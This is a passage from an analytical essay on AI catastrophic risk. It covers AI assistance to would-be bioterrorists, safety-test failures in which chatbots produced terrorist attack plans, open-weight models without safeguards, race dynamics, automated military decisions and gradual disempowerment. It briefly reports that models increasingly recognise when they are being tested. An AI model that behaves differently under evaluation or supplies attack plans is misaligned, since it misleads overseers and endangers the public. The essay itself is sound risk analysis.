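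The laboratory results are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The completion rate for the core series was 5.2% among those with AI and 6.6% among those with only the internet. The novices with AI got further through the individual procedures, and a later statistical analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

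The completion rates amount to four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, the trial can rule out a huge effect, such as AI turning most beginners into competent virologists, but not a doubling. Small gains can also compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. There was no such effect in the trial, though someone who keeps trying for a year may benefit more than someone who has only a summer.

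The most informative result in this literature is the contrast between a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and almost none in laboratory work. Much of biology is tacit knowledge learned by watching and doing, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise unhealthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A high score on a virology test is therefore weak evidence that a model can help a beginner complete the physical work.

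The work may also be harder for an attacker than it was for the trial's participants, who had a working laboratory and no reason to hide. A terrorist would have to get materials, produce enough of the agent, keep it effective and spread it unnoticed. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, and a chatbot can't supply materials or keep a group of frightened people together for months.

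On the other hand, the models in the trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026, which is a long time in this field. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, and failing to rule out such help is much weaker than evidence that the models provide it. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how far material barriers still hold attackers back.

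Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because the specialised AI tools that biologists increasingly use, such as those for designing proteins, are most useful to people who already have training. LongtermWiki reports that RAND assessed 57 leading tools of this kind and put 13 in its "Red" category, which calls for action. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* is more pessimistic than the 2024 RAND study, mainly because it asks a broader question, covering how weapons-relevant capabilities might spread through conflicts and how AI might help groups plan and coordinate. It judges an increase in expected harm from catastrophic terrorism "likely or probable", particularly for biology, with more confidence about success rates than about the number or severity of attempts. Because this is a structured judgement by analysts, the laboratory trial should count for more on the narrower question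 of how much AI helped beginners in 2025.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper describes how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, sketches two hypothetical cases and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

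Casper, a computer scientist, told Pazzanese that a "major" event is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or computer systems, which companies and government institutes already test. He predicts that the model involved will probably be either open-weight or closed (available only through its developer's service) with poor safeguards.

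The prediction about models is useful because it directs attention to the weakest developers. A government that carefully tests the three best-known companies could miss the one whose model is misused. But the prediction covers most of the possibilities, and after an attack with a closed model, people might be tempted to call its safeguards poor because they had failed. The prediction would be more precise if someone listed in advance which companies' safeguards count as good.

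The threshold is also far below what most people mean by a global catastrophe. NotPetya, malware that Western governments blamed on Russia's military, caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017 without help from modern AI. An attack of that size by terrorists using an AI model would cause ten times the damage Casper's test requires, but it would be little evidence about whether anyone could start a pandemic. Casper's two points also leave the timing open, since the first major attack could come in 2027 or in 2032 even if both are correct.

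### Willing attackers

The short horizon assumes that some people want to use AI for mass harm and will try it soon. Violent people almost certainly use AI already. Juelich interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026, and they said the group had begun using AI years earlier. The editor's introduction to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes a group that used AI to improve its operations and become deadlier. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI to help plan it. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, opens with this case.

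These people wanted to commit familiar kinds of violence. Far fewer would choose a biological weapon, for the reasons Amodei gave about skill and motive. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is more relevant to that risk. According to *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, the company described several cases in which researchers tried to use its models for biological work with both beneficial and harmful applications. Anthropic says it disrupted them all. NTI concludes that some actors clearly will try to misuse AI.

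That conclusion holds for misuse in general, but the biological cases are ambiguous, since someone doing risky research isn't necessarily planning an attack. A company also sees only the attempts it detects on its own service. The true number could be higher because careful attackers escape notice, or lower because some flagged users meant no harm.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. If so, there will be a lot of malicious use within two years, but perhaps very little of it will be catastrophic. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* conflicts with this less than it seems to, because a small rise in the success rate of an extremely deadly attack can add a great deal of expected harm without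 changing the ordinary pattern of terrorism.

### Safeguards and the open-weight lag

Safeguards on closed models fail often enough to be a concern. Juelich recounts that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Both results show that the models will answer such requests, but they don't measure uplift, because a determined person might have written a similar plan without AI, and writing a plan is the part of an attack that AI makes easiest.

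Safeguards that sometimes fail are still useful, because each attempt at misuse gives the company another chance to notice. It can then close the account, tell the authorities and repair the gap, as Anthropic says it did. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids all of this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes shifting the work to governments, with national security, cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies setting up teams to track misuse of open-weight models and practise responding to it.

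How long safeguards on closed models can help therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. It also found that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within about a year. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind. If that continues, people will be able to do whatever today's leading closed models can do, without the safeguards, well before the two years are up. Refusals by closed models might delay misuse by six months or a year, which is useful only if someone uses that time to strengthen other defences.

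This estimate of the lag is uncertain because it comes from general benchmarks. An open-weight model that matches a closed one at programming may know less about dangerous biology, especially if its developer left that material out of training. The lag could also grow if governments or companies stop releasing their best models. But the assumption already holds for hacking. The NCSC names cheap open models as part of the cause of the autumn's attacks, and the attackers CrowdStrike described didn't need recent ones.

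### Whether defenders are slower

In cybersecurity, defenders seem to be slower than attackers at present. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has warned that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can adopt a new tool in an afternoon and accept that it sometimes fails, while a hospital has to check that an update won't shut down its scanners.

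The same agency expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own the systems, can monitor them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Martin reports that Britain is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot on the government's networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. Today's attack tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though future ones may be quieter.

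Both of the agency's judgements can be right, since one is about the next few years and the other is about the long-term outcome. How long the transition takes will depend on money and habit. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that engineers know how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so are too weak. Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

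Biological defences take longer to deploy than software defences because they require more physical work. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. AI may speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection, but people would still have to build the laboratories and deliver the doses. If novices with AI become capable of a biological attack in the next two years, most of the defences available will be those that exist now.

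### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

GPT-5, the earlier of the two models that Hendrycks had guessed might be dangerous in biology, came out in August 2025. That year, several companies decided they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Hendrycks had therefore predicted very accurately when developers would start to worry. His guess looks early as a forecast of what a beginner could do in a laboratory, but the trial ended at about the time GPT-5 appeared, so it couldn't settle that question.

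The two to three years in Amodei's Senate forecast ended in July 2026. Models did become much better at supplying knowledge, but the laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 they still didn't supply the practical skill. Amodei's forecast was also for a world without safeguards, and companies added them. One period without an attack therefore isn't enough to tell whether his forecast was right, the safeguards worked, or the danger was smaller than he thought.

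The cyber forecasts have done better. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". At the start of November, British officials had seen a surge in discovered vulnerabilities but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Cyber forecasters had a much easier task, since they were predicting an increase in something that already happened every day.

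### Whether the risk peaks or stays

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that fed it. The comparison holds only if most of the danger comes from old flaws that organisations have tolerated for decades. In that case, AI would find the flaws, attackers would exploit some, and engineers would repair the rest. The risk would rise for a few years, then fall as fewer flaws remained.

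Ordinary cybercrime seems likely to peak within the next few years, provided that defenders automate repairs, but it may not fall very far afterwards, and a lasting decline is much less certain. Companies keep writing new software, probably faster than ever with AI, and small organisations may never repair their old software. Attacks also don't get flaws fixed if victims pay the ransom and carry on as before. And better models will find subtler flaws that earlier models missed.

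Biology has no finite set of flaws that defenders can find and fix. The human immune system can't receive a general update, and developers can't withdraw open-weight models once people have copied them. The number of people with access to a given level of biological knowledge will therefore tend to grow as hardware gets cheaper. Physical barriers might last for years, or automated laboratories might lower them too. Better screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air could reduce the danger, but someone has to put these measures in place. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected "material residual risk" to remain even after a serious policy effort, because models keep spreading.

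On this evidence, the biological risk is at least as much a ten-year problem as a two-year one. The total risk depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls. A chance of catastrophe that starts at 1% a year adds up to about 2% over a decade if it halves every year, but nearly 10% if it stays constant. In the constant case, about four-fifths of the total comes after the first two years.

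## How do competition and dependence cause harm without anyone intending it?

Competition can push developers to take risks that affect everybody because a rival would otherwise get ahead, and it can push companies and armies to hand decisions to AI because people are too slow to keep up. Governments and employers may also come to need people so little that they stop looking after them.

### How a race makes risk-taking pay

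Suppose a company can release a model six months early by skipping some safety tests. Releasing early earns it an extra $1 billion but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so releasing early looks very profitable. The company keeps the whole gain and bears about 1% of the risk. These figures are invented, but real companies face the same kind of incentive.

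Economists call the part of the damage that falls on other people an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between AI developers, separates this externality from two other reasons to hurry, impatience and the contest to finish first. A company that had to pay for all the damage it risked would be more careful, but it might still hurry if the winner takes most of the market.

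As foreign carmakers took a growing share of American sales in the 1960s, Ford planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the car reached customers ahead of schedule with its fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. People died in the fires, and a jury later found Ford liable.

Good intentions offer limited protection against competitive pressure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, then adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which eventually decided that it had to sell products too. A company founded to be careful can clearly end up adding to the pressure on everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and conclude that such values "do not stand a chance" against competition,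 which seems too strong because companies still differ in how careful they are.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. Its 338 participants played a development game in pairs. In each round a player could make a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

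Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They paid more attention to their rival, and were more likely to make an unsafe move if the rival had just made one. Falling behind tended to have the same effect. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, so the test should be repeated. The temptation to act unsafely is probably stronger in an AI race, where much of the risk falls on others, than in the game, where it fell on the player who took it.

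### One state's decision in numbers

Hendrycks's military example, in which a state builds dangerous AI at a 5% risk but might stop at 30%, fits a simple rule. The state builds if

p·L < q·D

where p is the added chance of losing control of the AI, L is how bad that loss would be, q is the chance of defeat by a rival if the state abstains, and D is how bad defeat would be. Hendrycks gave the percentages on the Future of Life Institute podcast but no formula, so the values of q and D here are assumptions.

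Suppose leaders expect a 50% chance of defeat if they abstain (q = 0.5) and consider defeat one-fifth as bad as losing control (D = 0.2L). The expected loss from abstaining is then 0.5 × 0.2L = 0.1L. The expected loss from building is pL, where p is the chance that building leads to loss of control, so they build if p is below 10%. They would build at p = 5% and abstain at p = 30%.

Making D smaller than L is reasonable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a similar choice and treats the two outcomes as equally bad, but notes that this is probably unrealistic because states would rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them.

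The rule explains why convincing everyone that the risk is 5% would not stop leaders from building. Suppose leaders first estimate the risk at 1%, and scientists then persuade them that it is 5%. The leaders accept the evidence and build anyway, because both estimates are below the 10% threshold. New evidence changes their decision only if it moves their estimate across that threshold.

Safety research can increase some risks for the same reason. If researchers cut the technology's risk from 30% to 8%, a state that had been holding back now builds it, and the risk from that state's programme rises from zero to 8%.

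The *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a more extreme example, in which leaders accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. Under the rule, this choice makes sense if 0.10·L < 0.99·D, which holds for anyone who considers defeat at least about a tenth as bad as extinction, as many wartime leaders probably would.

History also gives some reason to doubt that leaders would stop at 30%. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But that risk built up during a confrontation, when backing down also had drawbacks, and he didn't choose it in advance.

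### What would change the decision

Dividing both sides of the rule by L gives a threshold of q × D/L, and the state builds if p is below it. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Situation | q | D/L | State builds if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Defeat is less likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Defeat is less terrible | 0.5 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Defeat is certain | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
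| Defeat is as bad as losing control | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

At a risk of 5%, the state stops in the second and third rows, even though its view of the AI hasn't changed. A state can lower q if it has protection that doesn't depend on winning the race, such as nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, or if it can verify that its rival has stopped. D falls if the loser can expect to keep its independence and share in the benefits, while talk of permanent dominance raises it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which states see coming second as an infinite loss and give up safety measures for speed, however large the possible catastrophe.

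The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, which hides an important way out. Suppose each state that builds adds a 5% chance of losing control, L is 100 points and D is 20. If only the rival builds, the state faces a 50% chance of defeat. If both build, they stay level and neither defeats the other. This table gives one state's expected loss, rounded:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
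| State abstains | 0 | 15 |
| State builds | 5 | 10 |

A state that acts only from fear loses less by building if its rival builds, but does best to abstain if its rival abstains. Both outcomes are stable, so two such states could stop racing if each were sure the other would stop too.

Ambition makes this harder, because if winning alone is worth 8 points, a state gains by building even when its rival abstains. Both then build and lose 10 points each, though they would have lost nothing if both had abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual case for racing, which it describes as this kind of dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

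*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version in which two states can either race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up. If both consider the catastrophe severe enough, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If they consider it more severe still, each would pause whatever the other did. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for pausing to make sense.

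Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to win.

### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state that races faces three dangers: a rival may still overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. The simple rule counts only loss of control as a cost of building. With the other two included, the state builds if

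p·L + w·W < (q − r)·D

where w is the added chance of war, W is how bad the war would be, and r is the chance of defeat even if the state builds. Suppose that building only halves the chance of defeat, from 50% to 25%, and adds a 5% chance of a war as bad as defeat. The right-hand side is then 0.05L and the war costs 0.01L, so the threshold drops from 10% to 4%. The state that built at 5% should now abstain. Much of the case for racing therefore depends on the assumption that racing works.

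Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of powerful chips, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American leaders who believe in the race overestimate q and could make their estimate come true by provoking China. But public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and that uncertainty alone may keep q high.

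Leaders will also disagree about p. Suppose the true risk is 12%, above the 10% threshold, and ten states estimate it at anything from 6% to 18%. The states with estimates below 10% will build, and everyone will bear the risk. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for all.

Companies face a similar choice about speed. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this choice as a game between two firms that can each move at any speed from a full stop to a sprint, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises steadily. In one outcome, equally advanced firms both pause when they are slightly above the safe level but race when they are far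 above it, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. That suggests an early pause is easier to keep than a late one. Faster safety research doesn't rule out racing in this model. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, related work finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

A race ends in catastrophe only if the technology is dangerous and the rivals remain too closely matched, or too frightened of each other, to slow down when they see warning signs. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, loss of control would not be a serious risk of racing, though the danger of war would remain.

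### Decisions that move too fast for people

A state can lose control of events even if it wins an AI race and its AI is perfectly obedient. Imagine two armies whose officers each need ten minutes to check a report of an attack and choose a response. One army cuts this to two minutes by having AI recommend the response, so that an officer only has to approve it. The other army now has a strong reason to go faster, and eventually lets its system respond within seconds. Its officers still have the authority to intervene, but the exchange will be over before they have read the report. Neither army wanted this outcome or gained a lasting advantage from it.

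In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass on the warning. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. They also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The market quickly recovered, but a "flash war" might kill millions before anyone understood how it had begun.

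Several governments have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all nuclear powers would keep to this, because automatic retaliation might appeal to a weaker country that was falling behind. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

In civilian life the same process is slower and has more to do with cost. A hospital that lets AI run its staffing and supplies may at first keep a few people who know how to do the work, but not replace them when they retire. The managers can still switch the system off, but then nobody knows which nurse should be on which ward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the useful question is whether an organisation could reverse such a decision in practice, whatever its legal rights. An independent backup, people who still have the skills, and a tested procedure would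 make that easier. All of these cost money, so a competitor without them can charge less.

Refusing to delegate decisions to AI may not help much either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, in which human-only firms can disappear suddenly once production by AI becomes cheaper. Such a firm might keep full control of its decisions until it closes.

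Nominal control can be harmless. Airline passengers, for example, have no control over the aircraft and are usually better off for it. Nominal control becomes catastrophic only if people depend on AI for things they can't live without, the systems fail or pursue the wrong goal in many places at once, and nobody can take over in time. Competition mainly makes it more likely that nobody can take over, because spare capacity and practice seem wasteful until they are needed.

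### Values that cost performance

Allan Dafoe has extended the argument beyond safety. If competition is intense enough, it can erode anything people value that reduces performance, such as privacy, equality or human judgement. This can happen even if nobody opposes these values, because those who give them up do better than those who keep them.

Suppose two companies start out the same size. One insists that people make all the important decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 30%. After ten years the careful company is about 2.6 times its original size, so its managers may feel that their policy has worked. But it now has only about 16% of the two companies' combined business. If the gap in growth lasts, its way of working will almost disappear from the industry even though the company never shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites earlier work by Dafoe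 on how economic and military competition constrains the overall result, even though people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while.

Competition can destroy the profits that companies are competing for. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers who are also customers. Suppose ten firms each pay $1 million in wages, which the workers spend evenly across all ten. A firm that replaces its workers with AI for $600,000 saves $400,000 and loses only $100,000 in sales, its tenth of their spending. If all ten firms do this, each saves $400,000 but loses $1 million in sales. In the paper's simplest case, every firm replaces its whole workforce, although all of them would earn more if they held back, because each would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement to do so. The model is deliberately simplified and omits much of the real economy, including the possibility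 that workers soon find new jobs.

Dafoe's argument applies only to values that reduce performance, and many don't. A company that treats its engineers well, for example, may attract better ones. Even when a value does reduce performance, a law can protect it by requiring every competitor to uphold it. Governments banned child labour even though employing children lowered factories' wage bills. The argument is strongest where no such law can reach all the competitors, which is usually the case between countries.

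### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, begins with why governments and companies serve people. People deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and boycotting products, but the paper puts more weight on institutions' need for people. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. To make money, a company therefore needs people to do the work and to buy what it produces.

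If AI does the work more cheaply, companies have less reason to pay people, who then have less to spend. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, so their revenue depends less on an educated and healthy population. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, which limits what even a dictator can do. Replacing them with machines would also remove that limit.

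Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It adds that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. People there live fairly comfortably but have little say in how their country is run. Norway is also rich in oil and has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. The comparison therefore supports the weaker claim that a government has less reason to listen to citizens whose money it doesn't need, though good institutions can make up for this. It also supports the advice in *Position* to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive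 to do so.

People can become richer while losing influence over the economy. If the economy grows tenfold while their share of it falls from all to a fifth, they are twice as rich but have much less control over what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Even with twice the income, people would be poorer if food and housing cost five times as much.

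A healthy institution can't always rescue a failing one. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for revenue. A harmful institution can also influence the ones that should correct it, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades.

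*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, takes a more hopeful view of politics, in which people keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners support this view, since they do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections can continue even when they no longer decide much, because politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain the law. Pensioners also live in countries that still need workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how well voting rights would hold up in a country where almost no one's work was needed.

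In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the more general criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They largely leave out conflict, organised resistance and changes of mind, so society seems to slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of the overall picture, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, for example because surveillance could stop protests before they start. Jedlička's alternative includes major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. That is not especially reassuring, but it makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely.

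Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if several demanding conditions were all met. AI would have to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them leverage, including the police and the army. Property and voting rights would have to be too weak to make up for that loss. People would have to lose power in every powerful country, or the countries that kept people in charge would have to fall so far behind that they no longer mattered. And people would have to notice too late or be unable to agree on what to do.

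### What restrained earlier races

An obvious objection is that people have restrained dangerous competition many times. Customers avoid unsafe products, courts make companies pay damages, governments regulate and countries sign treaties. Cars became much safer after the Ford Pinto, although someone extrapolating from that case would have expected them to become more dangerous.

Consumer choice works best when buyers bear the risk themselves. Parents pay extra for a safe child seat, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. But a customer who buys a cheaper AI service from a reckless developer gets the full discount and bears only a tiny share of any global risk. The customer may also want a faster answer with no human to wait for, which is the same thing that drives delegation. If people's incomes shrink relative to the rest of the economy, their power as customers shrinks too.

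Liability covers some of the harm that customers ignore. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if nobody can prove that it was careless. This would make companies take ordinary accidents seriously, and the habits they form could prevent some larger ones. But on the podcast Hendrycks pointed out that no company could pay for the destruction of civilisation. Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer uses premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer a loss, and that fails if everyone suffers a loss at once.

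Regulation is the strongest answer to a race between companies, since it can slow all of them in a country together. But it has often come only after people have died, as with the Ford Pinto, and that would be too late for an accident that nobody survives. Smaller disasters may well come first, and governments could act on those. A military race is harder to regulate because the government that would write and enforce the rules is itself racing. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

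That leaves treaties, which have a better record than some pessimists admit. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. Treaties deserve part of the credit, along with alliances and the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium. But a treaty lowers q only if each side believes the other is keeping to it. With nuclear weapons, inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count, and that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

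Countries can do some useful things without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions for controlling AI for the same reason. If a rival is going to build the AI anyway, sharing them makes everyone safer. But if only the danger is holding the rival back, reducing that danger could persuade it to start. Sharing therefore works best alongside measures that make losing the race less likely or less terrible.

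## Will structural harm take a decade, or is it already under way?

The ten-year horizon depends on companies, armies and governments taking years to reorganise around a new technology. If they do, the competition that makes them depend on AI will take years too, however good the models become. The fullest version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity.

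### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor split AI progress into three parts. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn these methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt them by changing how they work. Each part has its own speed limit, and most benefits and harms come only with adoption.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

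AI has spread slowly where mistakes are costly. The two researchers had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of that software used statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

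Headline figures can also exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because a hospital, for example, would still have to test each new tool and retrain its staff. News that AI companies are speeding up therefore doesn't directly refute their argument.

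Narayanan and Kapoor are also fairly relaxed about races between companies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, and regulation largely ended those races by making companies bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Uber, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these results. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and a car crash harms the company's reputation within hours, while a developer that adds slightly to a global risk gets no such feedback.

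The essay leaves out military AI, saying it needs a deeper analysis. That is a large omission for anyone using the essay to estimate when structural harm will arrive, because war is the structural harm most likely to come quickly. The essay also concedes that when a person has to approve every AI decision, the person tends to approve decisions without scrutinizing them, or a less safe competitor wins. It proposes audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs instead.

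### What has changed since 2025

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. This added an important exception to the 2025 essay, which had claimed to cover arbitrarily fast progress in methods. Narayanan still doubted that anything a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

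By November the two had helped found a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and messier, open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which seems wise because such results go out of date quickly.

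Sales figures are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The growth rate has risen partly because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, makes up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also puts the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year.

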